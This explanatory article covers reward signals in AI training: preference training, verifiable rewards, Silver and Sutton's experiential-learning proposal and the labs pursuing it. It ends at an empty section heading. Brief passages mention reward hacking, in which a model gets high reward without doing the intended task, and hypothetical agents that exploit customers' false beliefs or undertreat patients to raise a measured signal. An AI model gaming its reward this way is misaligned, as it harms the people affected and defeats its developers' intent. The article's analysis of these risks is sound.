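# Training AI on real-world outcomes instead of human preferences

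## Human judgement and real outcomes as training signals

In training on real-world outcomes, an AI system learns from what happened after it acted or made a prediction. For example, a robot can learn from whether it picked up the cup it reached for, and a forecasting model that gave an event a 70% chance can learn from whether the event later happened. The more familiar approach, which shaped chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses people's opinions about which of several answers is better. Developers often use both kinds of training signal on the same model. The two can be hard to distinguish, because people can report outcomes, and a program can score an answer without any outcome having occurred.

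### Pretraining on human text

A large language model starts with pretraining. Developers give a neural network an enormous quantity of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is small when the network gave a high probability to the token that the author wrote. Truth affects the loss only indirectly, because predicting a widespread mistake lowers it as much as predicting an equally widespread fact.

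Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on what developers do after pretraining, compares a model's output before and after this further training. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, executive orders and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

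### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain a high score. Lambert introduces it with the example of a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F, with no prior knowledge of heating. At each step, it observes a state s, the room's temperature, and takes an action a, setting the heater on or off. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward, r(s, a), is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

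Reward alone is a poor guide in a cold room. Switching the heater on at 65°F earns nothing at that moment. The learner therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. The value function is the return that the learner can expect on average from a given state if it keeps to its present policy:

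V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The advantage compares one particular action with that average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Suppose the untrained thermostat turns its heater on or off with equal probability, and that at 65°F the expected return is 5 for on and 3 for off. The value of the state is then 4, and turning the heater on has an advantage of +1. The training algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. In the policy-gradient methods that language-model developers mostly use, each update is proportional to A(s, a) · ∇log π(a | s), where ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the network's weights that makes the action more likely.

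This process works the same way wherever the reward comes from. A thermostat's reward comes from a thermometer, but no instrument measures how well an answer explains opportunity cost, so preference training relies on people to judge it.

### Preference training, step by step

Most later recipes derive from the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors first wrote good answers themselves, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. OpenAI used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.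 In the last stage, which used no human ratings, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of high-scoring answers.

The reward model has to turn "this one is better than that one" into numbers. It does so with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which each item has a hidden strength. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

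P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Say a user has asked how to sleep better, and the half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 1.8 and answer B a score of 0.6. From the difference of 1.2, the formula gives a 77% chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26, and training changes the scores only slightly. If the rater picks B, the loss is −ln 0.23, or 1.46, and training pushes B up and A down more than three times as hard as it would have pushed A up and B down. Adding 10 to both scores would change none of this, so a reward of 1.8 has meaning only in comparison with the rewards of other answers.

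Because the reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited set of answers, a policy that optimises hard against it will tend to find answers that it overrates. Developers counter this with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

net reward = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β is the strength of the penalty. The log term, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

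The example continues with a β of 0.05 and answers of 100 tokens. If training has made each token of answer A about 3% more probable than it was in the starting model, the log term is roughly 3 and the penalty is 0.15, which reduces A's score from 1.8 to 1.65. The reward model overrates a gushing answer C at 2.4, but the policy can produce C reliably only by making each token 22% more probable. The log term is then about 20 and the penalty is 1.0, so C scores 1.4, less than A despite its higher raw score.

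Some variants drop one part or another. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, describes two of the best known. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs. In constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and these critiques replace most of the human comparisons as the training signal. Other developers prompt a language model to judge paired answers. In every variant, a person or a model rates the text of an answer, and training relies on that rating alone.

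A thermostat's action changes the room, and the next temperature reading reflects that change. In preference training, as Lambert explains, there is usually no next state. The prompt comes from a dataset, the policy generates one answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. There is normally no discounting, so the return is just that score and doesn't account for what a user later did with the answer.

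Early in the project, OpenAI asked its contractors to mark whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected class. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is respectable for such a loosely defined task, but their agreement is not evidence of what an answer's consequences would be. Customers had written most of the prompts, and OpenAI acknowledged that a contractor might misread what a customer had wanted.

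### Rewards from an automatic check

Some tasks can be checked without a rater. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's account of how it trained its model, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for replacing the reward model in preference training with a function that checks answers. The team kept the rest of the training objective, including the drift penalty. The function gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, for which a program extracted the final answer and compared it with an answer key. The other half were instructions containing a constraint that a program could test.

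The gains were modest and fairly narrow. The 8-billion-parameter version's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6, while its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter version's GSM8K score did not change. Adding the reward model's score to the result of the check gave noisier results than using the check alone.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the company DeepSeek, describes the same idea on a much larger scale. For mathematics, code and logic, the developers used fixed rules to reward correct answers and the required format. They did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had found such models prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

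Human comparisons are noisy, but nearly every one carries some information, whereas an automatic pass-or-fail check has little noise but may rarely produce a pass. The main difficulty then is finding any successes to learn from, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026). If a model fails all 16 of its attempts at a problem, every attempt earns exactly the average reward, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change. The same happens if all 16 attempts succeed. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

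Many tasks have no such check, so current training recipes mix signals. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, was trained using fixed programs to check code and logic, a language model to check answers in science and mathematics, and a comparison-based reward model for open-ended requests. In the technical subjects, the language model worked better than a standard answer-matching program, by 2 percentage points on average. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly found that using a strong model as the checker mattered most where answers were hard to verify. "Verifiable" rewards therefore now include some that depend on a learned model's reading of an answer. The term is stretched further when a language model grades an answer against a rubric, criterion by criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that training with rubrics comes to depend heavily on the quality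 of the grader.

### When a reward counts as grounded

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton, argues for AI that learns mostly from its own interaction with the world. It distinguishes human prejudgement, in which a person rates an action without seeing its consequences, from grounded rewards, which measure the action's effects on its environment. This distinction is more useful than one based on whether a person or a program produced the reward. OpenAI's contractors were prejudging in this sense, and the reward model extended their prejudgement to answers that no person had read.

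A reward is grounded if its signal comes after the consequences, regardless of who or what measured it. Knowing who or what measured it does, however, indicate what sort of errors to expect.

Silver and Sutton use the example of a cake. An expert who reads a proposed recipe and approves of it has prejudged it. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was dry has supplied a grounded reward, because the cake itself affected the report. Both signals are human and subjective, and the expert's report would be grounded too if the expert ate a slice. A signal can therefore be both human and grounded. The essay makes the same point with a dog, which learns entirely from experience, although people are a large part of that experience. A grounded signal can still be inaccurate. The eater may have a cold or be too polite to complain, and a good pastry chef's forecast could well be more accurate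 than one polite report.

What counts as "the consequences" depends on the goal. Silver and Sutton include likes in their list of possible grounded signals. Suppose someone with a headache reads a chatbot's advice and immediately gives it a thumbs-up. If the goal was to please the reader, the thumbs-up measures an outcome that has already occurred. If the goal was to relieve the headache, the thumbs-up is a prejudgement, because the patient gave it before knowing whether the advice would help. Similarly, a contractor who laughs at a joke has experienced most of its intended effect, so it is reasonable to call the contractor's rating grounded. A reward is grounded with respect to a particular outcome, so a developer's claim to train on grounded rewards is not very informative unless it specifies the outcome.

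Silver and Sutton propose exam results as a grounded reward for an AI language tutor, and this seems right. The exam measures what the pupil can do after being taught, which is a consequence of the tutor's actions, even if an examiner uses judgement to set the questions and mark the essays. If the AI sat the exam itself, the examiner's mark on its essay would be an opinion about an answer, much like a contractor's rating.

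A program's tests are grounded in real outcomes, but only barely. Running the code is a real event that happens after the model has written it. Lambert gives the example of a function for Fibonacci numbers with three tests, which check the outputs for 0, 1 and 10. The tests measure what the code did on those three inputs, but not whether it works on a fourth or is useful to the person who wanted it. Comparison with an answer key is even more weakly grounded, because it only matches one string against another. This does no harm in arithmetic, but in a subject where the key records what experts believed when they compiled it, a perfectly verifiable reward will still consistently reinforce any mistakes they made.

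A proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated axioms by stated rules, is the purest case of a reward that is objective without being empirical. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then, as Silver and Sutton recount, generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. Each verdict comes after the attempt, and nobody's opinion affects it. But the checker uses no information from outside the proof. An engineer may prove that a bridge will hold if its steel has a certain strength, but the proof doesn't establish that the steel has that strength. Silver and Sutton count AlphaProof as learning from experience, which is fair if experience means trying things and seeing the results, though the results here were information about logic.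 People also still choose the axioms and decide whether the formal statement captures the question they had in mind.

Finally, a language model can check whether an event happened. Suppose another model forecast in March that a bill would pass by June. In July, the checker searches the news and returns yes or no. Its verdict is grounded because it depends on what the legislature did, even though the checker may be the same kind of model that other developers use to produce prejudgements by rating the quality of answers. Unlike a thermometer, it can misread an article, confuse two bills or rely on a report that was wrong. In the worst case, the search finds nothing and the model answers from its own expectations. The reward is then a prejudgement, even though it comes after the June deadline, because it would have been the same whether or not the bill had passed.

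## Proposals for AI that learns mainly from its own experience

Chatbot developers train on outcomes late, if at all, after the model has learned most of what it knows from pretraining on human text. Some researchers instead want AI that learns mostly by acting and observing the results, and that keeps learning for as long as it runs. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, has held a version of this view for decades, and the design he published with David Silver in 2025 is based on it.

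### To know is to predict

An agent learns about the world only through its sensors and affects it only through its actions. In the lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton concludes from this that everything an agent knows about the world is a fact about its experience, which is the stream of sensations and actions in its ordinary interaction with the world. In this view, knowing something means being able to predict part of that stream.

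The idea has an exact form. The value function in the thermostat example predicted future reward. Sutton's general value function predicts any signal c, under any policy, and lets the discount change from step to step:

v(s) = E[cₜ + γₜ₊₁cₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁γₜ₊₂cₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ = s]

For example, a wheeled robot can learn to predict how far away a wall is. Suppose c is 1 on every step, the policy is to drive straight ahead, and γ is 1 until the bumper touches something and 0 from then on. The formula then counts the steps before contact. If the robot moves 5 centimetres per step, knowing that the wall is two metres away amounts to predicting 40. If it hits the wall at step 50 instead, it can learn from the error of 10 steps without anyone measuring the room.

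This is harder to apply to a fact such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, and Sutton admits to "quite a gap" between such facts and predictions about sensations. He hopes to bridge it with options. An option is a policy plus a condition for stopping, such as walking towards the station until you are inside it. An agent can learn a model that predicts its situation at the end of an option, however long the option took. When enough options are chained together (station, train, taxi), a fact about Paris becomes a prediction about what the agent would see. Sutton leaves open whether every useful fact can take this form. This fact would be easier to get from a guidebook, and he doesn't deny that designers can build some knowledge in. His claim is about what the knowledge means and how an agent could check it.

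Sutton exempts mathematics because he considers it true in any world and therefore not about this one. This is in slight tension with the 2025 essay, which uses AlphaProof as a leading example of learning from experience.

The OaK architecture is Sutton's plan for an agent that builds up predictive knowledge unaided. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk, sets out five steps that the agent continually repeats. It constructs a feature, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns an option that does so, learns a model of the option, and plans with the model. Without being given a list of skills, a household robot might represent "the door is open" as a feature, practise making it true, learn how long that takes and where it ends up, and then treat opening a door as a single action in a longer plan.

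### The 2025 design

Silver, then at Google DeepMind, had led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver and Sutton wrote their essay as a chapter for an MIT Press book. It is much less technical than OaK and describes an assistant that differs from a chatbot in how long it learns, what it can do, what rewards it and how it plans.

A chatbot's interactions are short, and little carries over from one to the next. The agent in the essay would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices could follow sleep, activity and diet for months and change its advice as trends appeared. It could also accept some short-term harm for a later gain. Such choices depend heavily on the value function. At the thermostat's discount of 0.9, a reward 180 daily steps away shrinks to about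 six billionths of its size. A discount of 0.999 would keep 84% of it, but the agent would then have to estimate the value of results that wouldn't arrive for months. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long, incomplete streams will need better methods of estimating value.

Besides talking, the agent could run code, call other software, operate a computer through the same screen that people use, or direct a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory. Prototypes of agents that operate computers this way already existed when the essay came out. Grounded rewards would replace expert ratings, which Silver and Sutton think limit a system because it can't learn a strategy that its raters undervalue. They define "grounded" broadly. For an agent looking for a stronger material, they would accept tensile strength measured in a materials simulator, although that reward is only as good as the simulator's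 physics.

The assistant would plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, it would predict how each would change the user's heart rate and sleep, what the user would say next, and how much reward would result. It would then compare its predictions with what happened and correct the model. Silver and Sutton expect such agents to find more efficient ways of reasoning than human language, though they leave room for a language model to choose or simulate individual steps of a plan. Human text would no longer be the main source of new knowledge.

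Reinforcement learning had already produced superhuman players of Go and poker, but Silver and Sutton concede that those systems never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones. In 2025 they thought existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was a strong enough foundation for doing so. A year later Sutton sounded much less satisfied with existing technology. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) quotes him as saying that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas.

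### A reward that the user can adjust

No single measurement makes a good goal for an assistant that has to help with whatever its user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward with two levels. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number as the reward. The user's request determines which measurements the network combines, and the user's later feedback changes how it combines them.

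For a user who asks to get fitter, they suggest a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The simplest such function is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ · (fall in resting heart rate) + w₂ · (extra sleep) + w₃ · (extra steps)

Heart rate is measured in beats per minute, sleep in hours a night and steps in thousands a day, each as a change from the user's earlier average. Suppose their weights start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 (these and the results below are invented). A month of hard evening runs would lower the heart rate by 4, reduce sleep by an hour a night and add 5,000 steps a day, for a reward of 0.8 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 1.8. A month of brisk morning walks would lower the heart rate by 2, add half an hour of sleep a night and add 3,000 steps a day, for a reward of 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.55, so the agent recommends the runs.

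The user tries them and reports being worn out. In response, the system raises the weight on sleep to 1.0 and cuts the weight on steps to 0.2. The runs now earn 0.8 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 0.8 and the walks earn 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.5, so the agent switches to walks. At the lower level it was maximising the measured signals throughout. At the upper level, the system was searching for weights that would make the user satisfied with the result:

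choose w to maximise U(π_w), where π_w = the policy with the highest expected return under reward R_w

U is the user's satisfaction, and R_w is the reward with weights w. A wearable device can supply thousands of readings for every judgment from the user, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of autonomous learning.

One user's monthly ratings could settle three weights in a few months, but the version with a neural network has far more weights, and those ratings would be far too few to determine them. The network would have to start with some idea that people who ask to get fit don't want to be exhausted, and the obvious sources for that are human text and other users' ratings. Silver and Sutton also note that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's real objective and the sensor readings as a means of pursuing it. On that reading, the scheme looks rather like preference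 training, except that the person gives feedback later and rates a month of results instead of a paragraph of advice. They offer the scheme as one possible approach and report no trial of it.

### Learning from video, bodies and laboratories

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also thinks that text is too narrow a source to learn from, but he gives reward a much smaller role because it provides far less information than video does. A failed grasp gives a robot one number, whereas a few seconds of video contain a great deal to predict. LeCun called reward the cherry on top of the cake of intelligence, a line that Sutton quotes on a slide about the field's slow acceptance of reward.

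LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that learns its world model mostly by predicting sensory data. The system predicts an abstract representation of what comes next, so it can ignore details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. It can do much of this learning without acting, by watching footage of people's actions. To act, it searches for the actions whose predicted results score lowest on a cost function. Designers fix one part of that function, and the system learns to estimate the rest. Sutton's agent has to learn from its own stream of experience, but the two proposals are similar in that most of the predictions in both are about things other than reward.

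Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl's 2024 position paper *A Call for Embodied AI* proposes an agent that combines perception, action, memory and learning. It aligns this agent with active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that an agent acts and learns to reduce the mismatch between what it expects to sense and what it senses. Goals are represented as expectations, so an agent that expects to be warm will move towards the heater. Sutton keeps reward as a separate number and does not think the agent needs a physical body. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he suggested that an experiential learner could exist entirely on the internet, for example by learning to route data packets better.

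Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers launched in 2025 with $300 million in seed funding, set out to build automated laboratories that test whether predicted materials work through physical experiments. Its approach resembles the science agent described in the 2025 essay, but without the simulator. It is also narrower than the other proposals because it requires a supply of useful experiments rather than a theory of how a mind acquires all its knowledge.

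### Ineffable Intelligence and LeCun's company

Silver left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company pursuing this idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reported a seed round of $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, Silver's stated goal is an endlessly learning superintelligence that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself.

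The plan is for agents to learn continually by trial and error in simulations. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, a newspaper profile, describes the simulations as world models inside the agent and mentions robotics and power grids among the intended uses. Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable energy source.

The profile also described the company as working in secret, and later news has been about its computers and recruits. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for building what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). In September, it added six people with the title of cofounder. Kahn noted that three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft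 II.

For now, the technical case for Ineffable rests on work that Silver and colleagues did before it existed. That record is strong in games, where the program practices on the actual game and the score is exact. A simulated power grid, by contrast, only approximates the real one, and someone has to decide how many minutes of blackout to accept in exchange for cheaper electricity.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is at a similar stage. The Next Web describes it as a $1 billion bet on world models rather than bigger chatbots. The best-known evidence for the approach is V-JEPA 2, a model Meta published in 2025, while LeCun worked there. It learned from more than a million hours of video and, after training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, could plan simple pick-and-place movements.

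### Oak Lab

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026. They have said more than Silver about what they think is missing. They object that a language model's weights stop changing once people start using it. Javed told Sequoia Capital that he has no objection to pretraining, and accepted that the coding company Cursor, which updates some models from its users' behaviour, does a form of continual learning. But Cursor pools data from many users for each update. Someone who wants to teach a model one particular thing has only a single stream of examples, and updating a whole network on one example at a time damages what it had already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

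Sutton considers it curable. In standard training, every weight changes according to the same step size, α. Sutton would give each weight its own:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ · ∂loss/∂wᵢ

Sutton's older algorithm IDBD learns these step sizes during training. It raises αᵢ when successive corrections to a weight point the same way and lowers it when they cancel out. In a small network that predicts ice-cream sales from the temperature and the last digit of a lottery draw, corrections to the temperature weight keep pointing the same way, so its step size grows. The lottery weight is pushed up one day and down the next, so its step size shrinks towards zero and it stops absorbing noise. A weight that has already settled at a useful value also ends up with a tiny step size, which protects it when new examples arrive. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton's earlier twelve-step programme, also covers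 the opposite case, in which an agent that slows its learning where the world seems stable can speed it up again when things start to change.

Oak Lab's first research post extends the method to neural networks under the name NetworkIDBD. The Next Web reported that in the lab's own tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in the data, while the standard method, stochastic gradient descent, also fitted the noise. The result is published, but it covers only one component and comes from tests that the method's inventors chose.

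The other part of the solution, continual backprop, appeared in *Nature* before the company was founded. In ordinary training, a network's weights start out random and gradually become less varied. Continual backprop, which Sutton described to Sequoia Capital, keeps adding units with new random weights, and further training shows which of them are useful. Sutton and Javed hope to combine the two methods over the next couple of years. Javed said they can't simply add the methods to an existing language model, because a network has to learn its step sizes from the start, along with everything else.

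The two founders also disagree with much of the industry about simulation. Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate the world, and has to keep adjusting its approximations to the part it is in. Sutton called synthetic training data "a big mistake" because a program that generates it can describe only a small world. When the interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that self-driving companies had trained successfully in simulators, Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep finding and fixing the simulators' errors. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

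This is partly an argument about cost, and it is weaker where the rules are few and known, as in Go. Oak Lab's objection applies fully to Ineffable if engineers write the simulations, but not if Silver's agents learn their own.

MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind system that Silver helped build, learned its own model of Go, chess, shogi and Atari games and planned with it. This contradicts Sutton's further claim that the field has no instance of a system learning a model and then planning with it, though he half expected someone to produce a counterexample. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done this with abstractions the system discovered for itself, is easier to defend. MuZero looks ahead one move at a time, whereas an OaK agent would plan with options of any length.

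The lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed conceded that this is impossible today, since holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. Sutton reasons that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so a design that ran on 2,000 watts now would reach the target by the mid-2030s. Oak Lab has not shown a 2,000-watt version. Javed expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones before they perform better, and he plans to start with a small team and expand it slowly, at first to perhaps five to fifteen people. A lack of impressive benchmark scores in the first years would therefore be weak evidence against the lab, but outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether it is progressing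 slowly or not at all.

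## The argument that outcomes can correct inherited human blind spots

Silver and Sutton want AI to learn from experience partly because people can all be wrong about the same thing. They suggest that an agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from five thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. With training material from a thousand years ago, it might have used God, and with material from three hundred years ago, Newton's mechanics. In their account, people moved past each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, and an agent that can't do this will only echo what people already think.

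An error of this kind is an inherited blind spot if everyone whose text, demonstrations or ratings trained the model shares it, because then none of them would correct it. The claim that outcomes can cure such blind spots rests on five premises:

1. Human text and ratings contain errors that people share.
2. Models trained on that text and those ratings inherit the errors.
3. Raters can't reward a good idea that they fail to recognise.
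4. Outcomes don't depend on what people believe.
5. A learner can use outcomes to overturn what it inherited.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but it makes the subject hard to study, because nobody can list the errors that everyone still makes. If a researcher can name an error, somebody has already noticed it, probably in a text the model has read. Experiments on current models therefore deal with common errors rather than universal ones. To study errors that nearly everyone once made, some researchers have trained models only on old books and newspapers.

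### What models inherit from human text

*If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a paper about language models in museums, describes an early test of the second premise. Lin and colleagues asked models 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models did worst. This is what we would expect if the second premise is true, because larger models are better at predicting what people write, including their misconceptions.

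Errors of reasoning are a different kind of test, because there may be no text that contains the answer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) used problems with numbers like these. One percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also comes back positive for 10% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who have the disease test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being ill, or about 8%. People often neglect the 1% and give a much higher figure.

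*CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected such base rates about as often as people do. GPT-4 also committed the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, about as often as people. Newer models do better. Jhang cites a 2026 experiment in which GPT-5 committed the fallacy in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people. In Jhang's own experiments, a model with near-perfect arithmetic on base rates was still swayed by how a question was framed.

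Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, checked whether the remaining errors resemble human ones. Seven models, all released by the end of 2025, made managerial decisions in 30 scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario came in two versions, which differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the decision. The models answered on a numbered scale, and Kraishan scored the shift:

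s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the detail, and n is the number of points on the scale. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means the answers shifted in the same direction as people's do. If a number mentioned in passing moves the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2.

Only anchoring, the pull of a previously seen number, ran in the same direction as in humans. On framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias, all seven models leaned the opposite way. With five scenarios per bias, however, only the reversal on framing was statistically reliable. The models were still biased, because they were sensitive to irrelevant details, but they hadn't simply copied human habits of judgement.

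*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) varied the stages of training separately to find the source of such biases. Models that shared a pretrained network had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their later training data. So the biases do seem to come from human text, and later training changes them, sometimes for the better. Human ratings can also add errors, such as flattery.

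Inherited blind spots are easier to see in models trained on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reported that talkie's answers described a second world war as doubtful and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. TimeCapsuleLLM, a hobby project trained on London publications from 1800 to 1875, will answer that travel to the moon is impossible, according to Hackaday's *Living In The (LLM) Past* (2026). These models are small, and a stronger one might reason well enough to reject some of its sources' assumptions, but these two learned their period's expectations from the text without being taught them separately.

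### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, since a rater who thinks an idea is bad won't rate it highly. How much this matters depends on how often good ideas look bad, which sometimes happens in Go. AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it played a move (move 37) that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Commentators suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

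An article from the Future of Life Institute notes that the point of AlphaGo's moves often became clear only later, and that some of them did little for conventional aims such as taking territory. An expert who rated each move as AlphaGo played it would probably have trained the program to avoid such moves.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go without any human games. It started with the rules and random play, and after three days of self-play it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind had also improved the network's design, so not all of the improvement came from leaving out human games. The same paper made a fairer comparison between two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other by self-play. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but within a day the self-taught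 network was the stronger player.

The two programs are weaker evidence about human ratings than they may seem, because both learned from wins and losses and differed in where they started. The comparison suggests that starting from human examples can hold a learner back even when its rewards are based on real outcomes. Move 37 suggests that a learner can overcome this, since the program that found it began by imitating humans. That is encouraging for language models, nearly all of which start from human text.

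Go also makes this kind of learning unusually easy. A program can play millions of games at little cost, the rules never change, and the winner is always known. At a panel covered in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning can be expected to work well in such conditions, whereas even harmless experiments on a physical system take time and money. Silver, on the same panel, agreed that it belongs in areas where mistakes are small. On a podcast from the investment firm a16z, one speaker called it a fallacy to assume that solving one thing clever people do must lead to solving the next.

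A good idea in medicine or engineering is also easier to defend than a good move in Go, because it can come with reasons, calculations or a cheap test that a sceptical rater can check, whereas Move 37 came with no explanation. Premise 3 is therefore strongest where an idea can be judged only by its results and the results come late.

### Outcomes that people have selected

A captain who believes a channel is deep enough will still run aground if it isn't. Premise 4 generalises from cases like this. But sales and stocks, which Silver and Sutton also count as possible grounded signals, depend heavily on what people believe. If a company rewards an agent for sales of a useless cold remedy, the agent will learn to sell it by exploiting customers' mistaken belief that it works.

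Physical measurements don't have this problem, but people still choose what to record. The Large Hadron Collider produces far more data than people and current algorithms can handle, so physicists discard much of it. At the panel Harris covered, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, who works on one of the collider's experiments, said she sometimes lies awake wondering whether they are throwing away major discoveries. An AI trained on the stored data would learn nothing from the discarded data.

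Instruments can have blind spots too. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. It reads too high more often in patients with dark skin, and manufacturers long tested these devices mostly on people with light skin. If a hospital rewards an AI for keeping oximeter readings above 92%, the AI will undertreat some dark-skinned patients. Its reward will never reflect this error, though a laboratory test of the same patients' blood would reveal it.

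The question being tested can rest on an unstated assumption. A trial that compares two doses of a drug will show which dose does better, but without an untreated group it may not show that neither works.

Premise 4 therefore holds in a narrower form. Once people have chosen a question and an instrument, the reading doesn't depend on what they expect it to be, though this doesn't settle which results are worth having. The narrower premise is still valuable because raters who share a misconception will all repeat it, while even a faulty instrument is often wrong in a different way from the people who use it. When the instrument and its users disagree, people have a reason to investigate.

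### Whether the learner finds the correction

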